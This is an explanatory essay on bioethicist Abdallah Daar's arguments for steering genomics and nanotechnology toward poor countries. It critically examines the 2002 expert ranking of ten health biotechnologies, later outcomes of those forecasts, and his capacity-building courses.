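# Abdallah Daar on governing new technologies, from genomics to artificial intelligence

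## Why Daar treats unequal access to technology as an ethical problem

Abdallah S. Daar is a surgeon, bioethicist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Since about 2001 he has argued that governments, funders and scientists should govern new technologies so that poor countries share in the benefits. In his view, failing to do so is an ethical problem in itself, as safety and consent are. He developed this argument for genomics, which usually means the study of all the genes of an organism. Daar uses the word more broadly, for all the health biotechnologies that followed from the Human Genome Project, the international effort, finished in 2003, to read the full human DNA sequence. He includes vaccines and diagnostic tests. He and his co-authors also addressed nanotechnology, and he is a member of the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), which has since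 turned to artificial intelligence.

According to *Abdallah S. Daar*, an undated University of Toronto staff profile, Daar studied medicine in Uganda and London, earned a doctorate in transplant immunology at Oxford, and then went to the Middle East to help start two medical schools. He spent ten years as the founding chair of surgery at Sultan Qaboos University in Oman and moved to Toronto in 2001. He had encountered the question of who gets advanced medicine well before he wrote about genomics. In 1993, he presided over the first international congress on transplantation in developing countries.

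In Toronto, Daar directed the applied ethics and biotechnology programme at the Joint Centre for Bioethics (JCB). His most frequent co-author was the centre's director, the physician Peter A. Singer (not the philosopher Peter Singer). By 2004 their genomics and global health programme listed 25 projects, including ethical guidelines for drugs grown in plants, a stem cell module for high schools, and a 2002 ranking of the ten most promising biotechnologies for poor countries.

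### The equity argument

Daar, Sahni and Singer (2004), in *Genomics, biotechnology and global health*, give a compact version of the case. They do not number its steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Health inequity between countries is one of the most important ethical issues in the world.
2. Money for health research mostly follows the needs of rich countries.
3. A powerful new technology can narrow the health gap or widen it, and if nobody intervenes it will probably widen it.
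4. So governing a technology includes steering it towards neglected needs, as well as restraining the harm it might do.

Daar and colleagues illustrate the size of the gap with life expectancy, which they gave in 2004 as 80 years and rising in Canada, and 40 and falling in sub-Saharan Africa. AIDS was driving African life expectancy down at the time, but 40 is probably too low for the whole region. *Global health ethics*, a longer 2003 paper by Benatar, Daar and Singer, gives the same figure for sub-Saharan Africa as a whole in a table, but its text gives it for "some countries in Africa", which is the safer wording.

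An inequality such as a gap in life expectancy is not necessarily unjust. Benatar and colleagues accept that some inequalities are unavoidable and use the word "inequity" only for those that arise from unfairness. They define equity as equal shares for equal needs, or unequal shares in proportion to unequal needs. Calling the gap an inequity therefore requires a reason to think it is unfair, and the pattern of research spending is part of that reason.

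That pattern is usually summarized as the 10/90 gap. In the 2004 version, about 10% of public and private health research money goes to the health problems of 90% of the world's people. In the 2003 version, 90% of medical research money goes to diseases that cause 10% of the global burden of disease. Neither claim implies the other, because the first counts people and the second counts illness. Langlois (2005) observed in *The Governance of Genomics Science and Technology*, an outside review of the debate, that the statistic had become a kind of shorthand for health inequality. I would put more weight on a simpler figure in the 2003 paper, that 13 of the 1,223 new drugs developed between 1975 and 1997 were for tropical diseases.

 

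The claim that genomics would widen the gap rests mostly on precedent. Daar and colleagues feared a "genomics divide" that would repeat the pattern of information technology and agricultural biotechnology, whose benefits had been slow to reach poor countries. Weatherall, an Oxford professor of medicine, and a co-author from the World Health Organization (WHO) raised the same concern in a *BMJ* editorial, because rich countries had made most of the advances in genomics and partly owned them.

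Daar's position is distinctive for its emphasis on steering technology. In *Science* in 2001, Singer and Daar proposed a strategy of research, stronger local capacity, consensus building, public engagement and an investment fund. Most of these help get a technology made and used. The position also includes restraint. The 2004 paper counts nutrient-enriched crops among the promising technologies, but calls for careful safety assessment of genetically modified crops before their release.

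An obvious objection is that poor countries need clean water and working clinics more than genomics. The Corner House, a campaign group, made this case bluntly in *Deceptive Promises of Cures for Disease* (2002). It argued that only people who could pay would get the products of genetic research, especially while governments were dismantling and privatising health services, and that more such research would not change the conditions that make people susceptible to many diseases.

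Daar and his co-authors had conceded much of this by 2003. Benatar and colleagues write that saving lives in poor countries does not depend mainly on medical research. Deaths from tuberculosis and measles fell steeply as living conditions improved, before specific treatments existed, and the world had still not made good use of the drugs and vaccines it already had. But *Strengthening the Role of Genomics in Global Health* (Acharya, Daar and colleagues, 2004) cites a United Nations report that identified technical progress as the largest factor in reducing mortality rates. Technical progress includes old vaccines and cheap antibiotics, so that finding does not settle whether additional money should go to genomics. The objection still leaves room for a more modest claim, that if rich countries are going to spend heavily on genomics anyway, some of the money should go to the diseases of the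 poor. That claim is enough to support most of what Daar proposes, though it would not justify a health ministry in putting genomics ahead of sanitation.

### Genomic knowledge as a global public good

Daar's group also had an economic argument for sharing. *Genomics knowledge and equity*, which Daar and Singer wrote with Smith, Thorsteinsdóttir and colleagues, starts from the difference between a cake and the ozone layer. A cake is excludable, because its owner can keep others from eating it until they pay, and rival, because once one person has eaten it nobody else can. The ozone layer is neither, because nobody can shut a person out of its protection and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

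One laboratory's use of a gene sequence does not stop another from using it, and it is hard to prevent people who have knowledge from applying it. Economists call something with these properties across borders, such as knowledge or the ozone layer, a global public good. Nations as a group have reason to produce such a good for everybody and no reason to withhold it from any nation, even one that did not help pay for it.

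Yet not every country can benefit from free data, because using a published genome takes trained people, equipment, institutions and research networks, all of which cost money. Smith and colleagues conclude that a country without trained scientists is in practice excluded, and that genomics risks becoming a "club good", which members can share without using it up but outsiders cannot enjoy. This stretches the economists' term a little, because the country lacks the means to use the knowledge rather than being kept out by anyone. The distinction matters for policy because opening a database or waiving a patent removes a barrier but does not train geneticists.

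Patents are another barrier to access. Within one country, the public gives up free use of an invention for about 20 years and in return gets more inventions and published results. Smith and colleagues argue that this exchange doesn't work between countries, because people everywhere give up free use while the new products go overwhelmingly to countries with enough buyers to attract investment. Patents had also spread from genes to research tools, such as gene fragments and the software for analysing genomic data. World trade rules might oblige poor countries to recognise these patents.

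They propose keeping the patent system but loosening international rules, including through compulsory licences, by which a government allows others to use a patented technology. They also want research funds for neglected diseases and partnerships that charge rich countries more than poor ones. They disclose that the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline and Merck helped fund the Toronto programme. This funding may have made the proposals milder, although a drug company would be unlikely to pay for criticism of patents.

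The public-good argument applies to only part of what Daar calls "genomics". Using a sequence from an open database leaves no less for others, but a dose of vaccine given to one person can't be given to another. Langlois similarly describes genomic knowledge as public and its marketable applications as private. The case for getting the products to poor countries therefore has to rest on equity.

### Widening bioethics beyond the clinic

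Benatar, Daar and Singer (2005), in *Global Health Challenges*, thought bioethics was poorly equipped to explain why people in rich countries should accept this duty, because it had developed around the care of individual patients. The modern field dates from the 1960s and at first dealt with death and dying, reproductive medicine, and consent to research. Meanwhile, the income of the richest fifth of the world's people rose from 9 times that of the poorest fifth at the start of the twentieth century to 30 times in 1960 and over 80 times by 2000. Benatar, Daar and Singer wanted bioethics to also address the health of populations and the conduct of institutions and states.

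They list five things that would help: a global state of mind, attention to long-term self-interest, a balance between optimism and pessimism about globalisation, more capacity for ethics work in poor countries, and wider access to public goods such as education. Above all, they want solidarity, because they say that without it people ignore distant suffering and injustice. Here they follow the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that people develop solidarity by becoming more sensitive to others' pain, not by reasoning.

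This is an awkward foundation for an argument because it offers little to a reader who is not already moved by it. A theory of justice might have offered more, but political philosophers had mostly addressed what citizens of one state owe each other. John Rawls's principles for relations between peoples include a duty to assist those living under unfavourable conditions. The 2003 paper discusses Rawls and sides with critics who complained that he gave no principle for distributing wealth between countries, but it does not supply one either.

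The case for wider access has to rest partly on self-interest. For example, Benatar and colleagues cite a modelling study of hepatitis B in which the money needed to prevent one carrier in Britain could prevent 4,000 through a vaccination programme in Bangladesh. On average, about four of those 4,000 people would later have moved to Britain. Britain would therefore prevent about four times as many carriers at home by paying for vaccination in Bangladesh as by spending the same money on its own universal programme.

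This reasoning works only for diseases that spread between countries. According to the 2004 paper, arsenic in groundwater put between 35 and 77 million Bangladeshis at risk, but cleaning it up would bring Britain no comparable return. For problems like this, the argument rests on solidarity instead.

Others have made the same complaint about bioethics, and it could also be made about Daar's own programme. Rennie and Mupenda (2008), in *Living apart together*, observe that the field has tended to favour cutting-edge biotechnologies, including genomics, over issues that affect most of the world's people. Chan (2002), in *Genomics, Health, and Society*, describes a related shift at the WHO, which first planned its report on genomics as a study of ethical, legal and social implications but then gave priority to scientific and technological assessment. An ethicist working to harness a technology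 for the poor may have less time to ask whether it is the right technology for them.

The clinical focus has also persisted. In *The challenges of global bioethics*, ten Have (2022) counted 2,525 publications on ethics and Covid-19 in 2020, of which 1,419 (56%) dealt with the ethics of treatment. In the first half of 2021, the share fell to 802 of 1,729 (46%).

### Nanotechnology and the call for a moratorium

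In 2003 Daar and Singer, with Anisa Mnyusiwalla as lead author, published "Mind the gap", a paper on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. They found too little serious work on the field's ethical, legal and social implications, and wrote that "as the science leaps ahead, the ethics lags behind". Times Higher Education's *Getting society ready for nanotechnology* reported that the team worried a backlash was already gathering momentum, although most applications were still decades away. Singer called for more public dialogue about benefits and risks.

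The best-known call for a halt came from the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that asked governments to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its main reasons were that scientists knew very little about how such small particles affect human health and the environment, and that regulators had no rules designed for them.

Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer replied to the ETC Group that the only way to avoid a moratorium was to close the gap between the science and the ethics immediately. This answer is incomplete because it treats the moratorium as something to head off, and more ethics research would not show whether a given particle is toxic, which requires toxicology. The equity argument suggests a further reason to oppose a general halt, since it would also delay uses that might help poor countries. Daar and Singer pursued that side of the subject in a chapter on nanotechnology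 and the developing world for ten Have's *Nanotechnologies, ethics and politics* (2007), a UNESCO volume.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about who may speak for the poor. In an earlier paper, Singer and Daar wrote of the 2001 protests against the G8 summit: "Those protesting in Genoa are not the ones who are sick in Africa." They wanted to hear from opinion leaders in developing countries instead. Langlois replied that this assumes such leaders have the better mandate, which may be false where democracy is weak or the government abuses human rights. Her objection seems right, but it does not strengthen the mandate of campaigners in the North.

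The call for more ethics research succeeded, perhaps too well. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports within six years. They complained that much of this work was about remote possibilities, such as devices that read thoughts. Ethicists would begin with "if this becomes possible" and treat it as inevitable a sentence later. These ethicists mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities.

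Nordmann and Rip argued that ethicists have limited time and that they lend credibility to a visionary application by discussing it, though they did not deny that early reflection has value. They wanted ethicists to examine the quality of the promises before building on them. This also applies to Daar's position, because anyone who wants to steer a technology towards the poor has to judge which of its promises are likely to come true. The JCB had asked a panel of 28 scientists that question about genomics in 2002.

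## How the 2002 study chose ten biotechnologies, and how the choices fared

In April 2002 the World Health Organization (WHO) called for regular assessments of the advances in genomics that might help poor countries, in a report titled *Genomics and World Health*. Dickson, in an editorial about the report for the news site SciDev.Net, expected drug companies to be reluctant to develop products for people who could not pay high prices. Public agencies and charities would therefore have to pay for much of the work, and they needed a way to decide what to fund. That October, Daar, Singer and four colleagues at the JCB responded to the WHO by publishing a ranked list of ten biotechnologies for improving health in developing countries. The study was an exercise in technology foresight, a structured attempt to judge which technologies will matter over a set period.

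### The panel and its three rounds

*Biotechnology to improve health in developing countries*, by Acharya, Kennedy and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method. The Toronto team found scientists through literature searches and recommendations from people at the WHO and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. It invited 39, of whom 28 finished the study. About half worked in developing countries, and the rest came from one or knew the health problems of such countries well.

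The team chose scientists over policy makers because scientists know what current research might deliver. That is a good reason to have them judge whether a vaccine will work, but a weaker reason to have them judge whether people will accept it, which the panel also ended up doing.

The panel worked by the Delphi method, in which organisers question experts in several rounds and feed the pooled answers back to them. There were three rounds over five months, by email, fax, telephone and interview:

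1. The team asked which major biotechnologies could help improve health in developing countries within five to ten years. It sorted the answers into 51 technologies, and three outside scientists checked the list for overlaps.
2. Each panellist ranked ten of the 51 and gave reasons. A first place earned 10 points, a second place 9, and so on.
3. The team sent back the 12 leading technologies with a summary of everyone's reasons, and the panellists ranked them again.

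From the panellists' reasons, the team drew six criteria:

- Impact: how much the technology would improve health.
- Appropriateness: whether it would be affordable, robust, adaptable to local health care, and socially, culturally and politically acceptable.
- Burden: whether it would address the most pressing health needs.
- Feasibility: whether people could realistically develop and deploy it in five to ten years.
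- Knowledge gap: whether it would advance health by creating new knowledge.
- Indirect benefits: whether it would also help with things like income or the environment.

The team did not set these criteria before the first round, and it never gave them weights. One panellist could rank mostly on impact and another mostly on feasibility, and their points counted equally. Readers therefore can't tell from the final scores why a technology did well, and a health ministry that cared mainly about cost could not recalculate the ranking on that basis.

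### What the scores show

Daar and colleagues give the final scores. The last column, which shows each technology's lead over the next, is a simple subtraction.

| Rank | Technology | Score | Lead over next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple, affordable molecular tests for infectious diseases | 288 | 26 |
| 2 | Recombinant (genetically engineered) vaccines against infectious diseases | 262 | 17 |
| 3 | Better ways to deliver drugs and vaccines | 245 | 52 |
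| 4 | Environmental improvement (sanitation, clean water, bioremediation) | 193 | 13 |
| 5 | Sequencing the genomes of disease-causing organisms | 180 | 9 |
| 6 | Female-controlled protection against sexually transmitted diseases | 171 | 3 |
| 7 | Bioinformatics (computer analysis of biological data) to find drug targets | 168 | 9 |
| 8 | Genetically modified crops with added nutrients | 159 | 4 |
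| 9 | Recombinant drugs such as insulin | 155 | 26 |
| 10 | Combinatorial chemistry (making many variants of a molecule at once) to find drugs | 129 | – |

These numbers do not fit the points system from round 2. With 10 points for a first place, 28 panellists could give a technology at most 280 points, but the winner has 288. Neither Daar and colleagues nor Acharya and colleagues state the scoring rule for the last round. The full 117-page report, *Top 10 biotechnologies for improving health in developing countries*, has appendices on the panel, the suggestions and the criteria, but its table of contents lists no appendix on scoring.

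A first place was most likely worth 12 points, since there were 12 technologies to rank. In 2005 the same group gave 13 points for first place on a list of 13. The published scores also fit this rule. If each panellist gave 12 points, then 11, and so on down to 1, the panel would have given 2,184 points in total. The ten published scores add up to 1,950, which leaves 234 for the two technologies that missed the list, or an average of 117 each, just below the 129 for tenth place.

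If each place in a panellist's ranking is worth one point, a unanimous panel would have put 28 points between neighbouring technologies. The gap between third and fourth place is 52 points, nearly twice that, so the top three are clearly ahead of the rest. Fourth to ninth place span only 38 points, compared with 140 for a unanimous panel, so their order is close to arbitrary. Sixth and seventh place are 3 points apart, and a single panellist could have reversed them by swapping two technologies.

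The team's evidence of consensus was that 27 of the 28 panellists had at least one of the three leading technologies in their personal top three. This test is fairly easy to pass, since someone who picked three of the 12 at random would pass it 62% of the time. About 17 of the 28 would pass by luck, but 27 passed, which suggests real agreement about the leading group, though not about the order within it.

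### What a list of biotechnologies can establish

The panel compared biotechnologies only with each other, so its list can't show that any of them would do more good than latrines, condoms or health education.

The Toronto team nevertheless concluded that the results undermined three common assumptions: that biotechnology is irrelevant to the poor, that it does little to prevent disease, and that poor countries cannot afford it. This seems too strong to me for a survey, because experts in biotechnology who are asked to name useful biotechnologies will name some. The team did have examples, such as recombinant vaccines that developing countries already made cheaply. But it had more opinion than data on cost in general, and it urged the WHO to study the cost-effectiveness of the leading technologies.

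*Biotechnologies to advance health in developing countries*, a 2003 summary based on the report and its press release, repeated the claim that biotechnology could lengthen and improve the lives of more than a billion people. That claim went further than the study, which ranked the biotechnologies over three rounds but did not estimate how many lives they would save.

The fourth-place entry that the panel scored includes sanitation and clean water, but the team's articles discuss it mainly as bioremediation, the use of microbes and plants to break down or collect pollution. Some of its 193 points may have been votes for clean water.

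The team anticipated the complaint about proven measures. It wrote that its focus should not diminish measures already available, such as condoms, sanitation and nutritional education, and that the world needed a balance between old and new. This is reasonable, but the ranking does not help find that balance, which would require comparing what each option costs and how many deaths it prevents.

A public health researcher at the same university made the most developed version of the opposing case in 2005. She was criticising Grand Challenges in Global Health, a research programme that the JCB had helped with, but most of her argument also applies to the 2002 list. She argued that existing measures could prevent about two-thirds of child deaths, so a shortage of scientific knowledge was not the main problem. She cited Uruguay, where infant mortality barely changed for almost four decades despite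 public health and medical efforts, then fell steeply after the government introduced family allowances in 1943. She also feared that new technology would displace older measures, and thought that an effective vaccine against diarrhoeal disease, for example, would probably make clean water seem less urgent.

The point about existing measures is hard to dismiss, although some new technologies partly answer it by making old ones easier to use, as a vaccine that needs no refrigerator would. The evidence from Uruguay comes from one country, where other things were also changing in the 1940s. Events since the study give little support to the fear of displacement. The WHO recommended vaccines against rotavirus, a major cause of severe diarrhoea, for all countries in 2009. The share of the world's people with safely managed drinking water still rose, from 69% in 2015 to 73% in 2022. It might have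 risen faster without the vaccines, but there is no obvious sign of that.

Funding is another reason for caution. GlaxoSmithKline and Merck helped fund this study too, along with public bodies such as Genome Canada, whose purpose is to support genomics. GlaxoSmithKline was developing the malaria vaccine that the team used as a leading example. Nothing suggests that the companies influenced the panel's votes. Funders like these are more likely to affect which questions researchers ask, and this programme was about biotechnologies.

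### The forecast against later events

The panel looked five to ten years ahead, to between 2007 and 2012. The four technologies that are easiest to check have had a mixed record since then.

Diagnostic tests did best. This was a fairly safe forecast because some already existed. Acharya and colleagues describe a malaria dipstick that was about as accurate as microscopy during an outbreak in Honduras in the 1990s. In 2010 the WHO recommended testing every suspected case of malaria before treatment, and manufacturers have since sold billions of rapid tests. The WHO also endorsed Xpert MTB/RIF in 2010, an automated test that copies and detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in about two hours.

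Getting the tests to patients took longer. In 2023 only 48% of people newly diagnosed with tuberculosis had received a rapid molecular test as their first test. Better tests alone don't necessarily save lives. When South African researchers randomly assigned laboratories to use Xpert or the microscope, they found no clear reduction in deaths, perhaps partly because doctors were already treating many patients based on symptoms.

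The malaria vaccine arrived late. Daar and colleagues reported in 2004 that the leading candidate, RTS,S, had protected 71% of adult men in a Gambian trial. Acharya and colleagues add that this figure covers only the first nine weeks. The trial found no protection in the six weeks after that. A much larger trial in African children later found that four doses cut malaria cases by 36% over about four years.

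The WHO recommended RTS,S for children in October 2021, nine years after the period the panel had considered. In pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, deaths among eligible children fell by 13%. A second vaccine, R21, followed in 2023. The Serum Institute of India makes it for a few dollars a dose, which fits the Toronto team's hope that manufacturers in developing countries would bring prices down.

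The panel was right about the need for female-controlled protection against HIV, but the products its supporters were most hopeful about in 2004, vaginal gels called microbicides, failed. Acharya and colleagues named three of these gels (Carraguard, BufferGel and PRO2000), none of which prevented HIV infection in large trials. They also reported that the International Partnership for Microbicides, a non-profit developer, expected to deliver a safe and effective product by 2010. It eventually delivered one, a vaginal ring containing the drug dapivirine, which cut infections by roughly 30% in trials and which the WHO recommended in 2021.

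A much better option, lenacapavir, came from ordinary drug development. It is injected twice a year, and in a trial whose results came out in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected with HIV. The WHO recommended it in 2025. Because lenacapavir is a conventional synthetic drug, it counts as a success for the panel only if "female-controlled protection" names a goal rather than a biotechnology, as it seems to.

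Nutrient-enriched crops did worst. The main example was Golden Rice, engineered to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Acharya and colleagues also described a high-protein potato in the final stages of testing in India, but it had still not reached Indian markets twenty years later. Meanwhile, conventional breeders produced sweet potatoes rich in vitamin A and beans rich in iron, which millions of farming households now grow. Daar and colleagues had noted in 2004 that smarter breeding might make genetic engineering unnecessary for some traits.

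Of these four technologies, the two ranked higher fared better than the two ranked lower. This is only weak evidence that the panel had foresight, because four cases are few and nobody has checked how the 41 technologies that missed the list turned out.

Insecticide-treated bed nets, which the panel's question excluded, produced the largest gain against malaria in this period. Researchers at the Malaria Atlas Project estimated in 2015 that control measures had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, and they credited the nets with 68% of that. This supports the critics' view that existing tools had the most to offer. But donors paid for hundreds of millions of nets in the same years that they paid for vaccine research, which counts against the idea that such research displaced spending on existing tools.

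### Grand Challenges in Global Health

The ranking's most visible consequence was an invitation from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. *The Grand Challenges Discourse* recounts that Bill Gates announced the Grand Challenges programme at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2003. He said that the mathematician David Hilbert's 1900 list of open problems had inspired it. Each grand challenge was to name a scientific or technical advance that would remove a major obstacle to dealing with a serious health problem in poor countries. The foundation committed $200 million.

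Daar and colleagues say the 2002 report led the foundation to ask the JCB for help with methods, but they don't say how much of the Delphi approach was kept. Scientists around the world sent in more than 1,000 ideas, and a scientific board settled the final list of 14 by discussion at a meeting.

The two lists overlap a good deal. Two of the challenges were to develop vaccines that need no refrigeration and vaccines that need no needle, which both belong to the panel's third category. Others were to put a full range of nutrients into a single staple crop and to test patients for several conditions at the point of care. But none of the 14 concerned environmental clean-up or female-controlled protection, which the panel had ranked fourth and sixth. Some of the overlap would probably have occurred without the study, because global health specialists had wanted heat-stable vaccines for years.

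The programme grew quickly, and by 2007 it had 44 projects, more than $450 million and scientists from 33 countries (Singer, Taylor and colleagues, 2007, *Grand Challenges in Global Health*). Singer and Daar took part in its ethics programme. Its original call had excluded poverty, access to care and delivery systems, and the slow spread of tuberculosis tests suggests that these were major omissions.

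Another critic, a network of health activists called the People's Health Movement, complained in the mid-2000s that genome technology had produced "precious little return" in proven tests and treatments. That was fair at the time, but the first draft of the human genome was only a few years old.

### The 2005 nanotechnology ranking

The group next applied its method to nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and the Developing World* (Salamanca-Buentello, Persad and colleagues, 2005), a team that included Daar and Singer asked which applications were most likely to benefit developing countries within ten years. They widened the question from health to include water, agriculture, nutrition, energy and the environment. They gave panellists the six criteria from the start, whereas in 2002 the criteria had emerged from the answers. Of 85 experts, 63 finished, and 60% of those came from developing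 countries.

The panel ranked energy storage, production and conversion first, followed by agricultural productivity, water treatment and disease diagnosis, according to *Harnessing Nanotechnology to Improve Global Equity* in Issues in Science and Technology. Agreement was better documented than in 2002, with most panellists placing at least three of these four in their own top four. The team proposed a nanotechnology version of Grand Challenges to fund the work.

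In *Nanotechnology for the Poor?* (2005), Foladori and Invernizzi replied that the ranking treated social problems as if a suitable technology would solve them. They pointed out that companies were already patenting nanotechnology products, and that drug companies had recently fought countries that wanted to make their own HIV drugs. They also argued that countries could control malaria without nanotechnology. Henan province in China cut malaria by 99% between 1965 and 1990, and Viet Nam cut malaria deaths by 97% between 1992 and 1997.

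Both campaigns relied on insecticides, bed nets and artemisinin, a drug that Chinese scientists had isolated from a traditional remedy in the 1970s. Their impressive results show how much organisation can achieve with existing technology. Salamanca-Buentello and colleagues had written that nanotechnology was no "silver bullet" and that social context mattered, although their ranking took little account of this.

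The Covid-19 pandemic made the worry about access look better founded. *Nanomedicine for the poor* reports that vaccines that depend on nanotechnology made up three in four of the Covid-19 vaccines that rich countries had procured by the end of 2020, and one in ten of those that middle-income countries had procured. In the first half of 2021, they made up one in 285 of the doses secured by COVAX, the scheme that supplied the poorest countries. Salamanca-Buentello and Daar returned to the subject in 2021 and, as *Nature Nano Talks* notes, called for "nanoequity" in both the design and the distribution of medical nanotechnology.

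Foladori and Invernizzi also objected to the panel itself. Three members of the Toronto team had earlier accused Prince Charles and the ETC Group of ignoring the voices of people in developing countries when they warned about nanotechnology. The ranking was supposed to help fill that gap. But scientists who work on nanotechnology have their own reasons to favour it, wherever they live, and the team had recruited them through contacts from an earlier study of the field. Such a panel can judge which applications look feasible in Brazil or India, but has no particular standing to say what poor people there would choose.

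## How the programme tried to build local capacity and involve the public

A ranking of technologies helps a country only if people there can choose among them, adapt them to local conditions and, ideally, make them. Daar's group called this ability capacity, and used the term to include the trained people, institutions, firms and rules that such work requires. In their 2004 paper, Acharya and colleagues concluded that developing countries had to be the main actors, and that technology transfer would not last unless the science behind the technology was transferred too. The JCB's most direct attempt to build capacity was a series of short courses on genomics and health policy, which it ran in five developing regions between 2002 and 2004.

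### The Nairobi course

The JCB ran the first course in Nairobi from 4 to 8 March 2002 with the African Centre for Technology Studies, a policy institute in the city. *Harnessing genomics to improve health in Africa* (Smith, Mugabe and colleagues, 2005) describes the 30 participants from ten African countries, who included scientists, officials, lawyers, journalists and staff of voluntary organisations. The organisers paid for travel and hotels so that cost would not keep anyone away. Even so, academics were heavily represented, only three participants were women, and nobody came from industry. Half of the 24 affiliations on the participant list are Kenyan or South African, and Mali was the only French-speaking country represented.

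The course assumed no scientific background. It began with a day on genome science and its uses in health, then covered innovation policy, business models, patents, ethics and international agreements. Daar led the ethics sessions, which included a case about sharing the benefits of genetic research. Four study teams had three 90-minute sessions to work out how Africa could best use genomics to improve health, and they presented their answers on the last day.

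The participants asked for a permanent regional network, political champions, a survey of Africa's research strengths, a study of how China, India, Cuba and Brazil had succeeded, seven regional research centres, and lasting sources of finance. They also wanted to use the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD), a programme African leaders adopted in 2001, to get genomics onto the political agenda.

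The network started first and mostly failed. A website and discussion board opened within two weeks, but the discussion soon died out. Few members answered a survey about what had gone wrong. Those who did said that hardly anyone outside well-equipped institutions had regular internet access, and that busy people needed a concrete project to justify the time. The organisers switched to an email list. More than two years later members still used it, mostly to pass on information rather than discuss policy.

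The course's influence on NEPAD is harder to judge. John Mugabe, who directed the African Centre for Technology Studies at the time of the course, later moved to NEPAD's science forum. NEPAD's first science workshop, in February 2003, passed resolutions that Smith and colleagues say overlapped considerably with the Nairobi recommendations. They reasonably take this as a sign of a widely shared vision, but it does not show that the course changed NEPAD's plans. NEPAD had already made science a priority, and Mugabe could have brought the same ideas to both meetings.

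### Muscat and the health ministers

The JCB worked with the WHO's regional office on the Eastern Mediterranean course, held in Muscat, Oman, from 20 to 23 September 2003. *Harnessing genomics to improve health in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (Acharya, Rab and colleagues, 2005) reports 51 participants from 13 of the region's 21 countries, this time including company executives. The programme was similar to Nairobi's, with added sessions on public engagement and on Islamic views of cloning and stem cells.

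The participants recommended that every country set up a national commission on genomics, biotechnology and health, whose members would include women, young people and civil society. Each country would survey its strengths and then adopt a national strategy. They also wanted a regional research fund. They saw bioinformatics as a good starting point, because a country can analyse published genomes without buying the equipment to sequence them.

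Weeks later, in October 2003, the region's health ministers urged their countries to establish national bodies for genomics and biotechnology. This was the clearest political result of any of the courses, and the choice of partner probably helped a lot. The WHO office already dealt with health ministries, so the recommendations had a route to ministers that the Nairobi recommendations had lacked.

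But ministers can easily make such a call. Pakistan had already set up a commission in 2001, and the papers on the courses do not report how many other countries later set one up. The Toronto group later wrote that the ministers had "adopted the recommendations" of the meeting. The earlier account, that the ministers called for national bodies, makes a narrower claim and is safer to rely on.

### Comparing the five courses

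The other courses took place in Kerala, Caracas and Hong Kong. *How can developing countries harness biotechnology to improve health?* (Daar, Berndtson and colleagues, 2007) compared the recommendations from all five courses, which together had 232 participants from 58 countries. Participants commonly asked for networks, surveys of existing capacity, clearer rules on patents and safety, public engagement and national strategies. The Indian course was the only one with participants from a single country. Its participants put little emphasis on regional cooperation and asked for independent regulators, while those in the African course wanted politicians to champion the subject.

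The five groups were not very independent, which weakens the argument by Daar and colleagues that such similar answers, reached independently, are robust. Daar and Singer designed all five courses and took part in each. Every group also received the same question, how best to harness genomics, which left little room to answer that a country should spend its money on something else. In Nairobi, Singer presented the JCB's own five-point strategy on the first day, and two of its points, stronger capacity and an investment fund, were among the participants' proposals on the last. Participants also deleted any recommendation that the group did not support, which hid disagreement.

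The 2007 paper acknowledges that there was no formal consensus process, that the recommendations are based on opinion rather than economic or scientific analysis, and that different participants might have produced different results. It argues that four days of discussion engaged people more deeply than a survey would have. That seems right, and the recommendations may well be sensible, but the agreement between the courses is weak evidence for them.

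There is even less evidence of results. Between 86% and 96% of participants were satisfied, depending on the course, but nobody measured whether their countries later spent more on research or made more of their own products.

The most concrete result that Daar and colleagues report is a deal over hepatitis B vaccine. According to a newspaper story, an Indian speaker at the Muscat course said that Pakistani delegates had received his talk so well that it led to bulk shipments of the vaccine to Pakistan and a transfer of the technology for making it there. The speaker was probably Khalil Ahmed, managing director of the vaccine maker Shantha Biotechnics, since he was the only speaker from India on the Muscat programme. If so, the evidence is his own account of his company's sale. The account is plausible because Shantha charged about $2 a dose when international prices were as high as $8 to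 $10.

### What seven countries had done

The JCB also used Shantha's vaccine as an example when it studied what had driven early successes in health biotechnology in Brazil, China, Cuba, Egypt, India, South Africa and South Korea. It treated each country as a "national system of innovation", meaning the network of public and private institutions that develop, import, adapt and spread new technologies.

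Long-term government support and close links between laboratories, companies and health services are recurring factors in the group's summaries. China joined the Human Genome Project, founded large sequencing institutes, and encouraged scientists abroad to come home, where many started small firms. Egypt's government backed Vacsera, a company that made genetically engineered insulin. Brazil had strong science but turned little of it into products, so its government proposed a law to bring universities and companies together. A South African advisory committee recommended regional innovation centres for the same reason. Education probably mattered too. Acharya and colleagues cite a United Nations report in which one in five South Korean university students took scientific subjects, compared with fewer than one in 20 in the Arab world.

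India succeeded partly because of weak patents. Its law protected the process for making a drug but not the drug itself, which pushed firms to find cheaper ways to make existing medicines. Most countries can no longer follow this route. World trade rules required India to grant patents on drugs from 2005, and only the least developed countries are still exempt. The courses' advice to develop patent rules for commercial biotechnology therefore differed from India's earlier approach.

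Cuba's vaccine against group B meningococcal disease, the first effective one in the world, is the group's best example of what local capacity can achieve. In the early 1980s the Cuban government set up an interdisciplinary team, the Biological Front, to explore biotechnology. The country was also facing an outbreak of group B meningococcus, a bacterium that causes meningitis and blood poisoning. Vaccines against other groups of meningococcus used the sugar coat around the bacterium, but the group B coat resembles molecules in the human body, so the immune system barely responds to it. *Effectiveness of a Serogroup B and C Meningococcal Vaccine Developed in Cuba* explains that Cuban scientists instead used small pieces of the bacterium's outer membrane and added the sugar coat of group C.

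Cuba introduced a candidate vaccine in 1985. In their 2004 overview, Daar and colleagues say its introduction "coincided" with a fall in cases, and they credit the joint commitment of the government, research institutes, universities and health system. The government later grouped many of its institutes in the West Havana Scientific Pole and kept paying for biotechnology through years of economic hardship.

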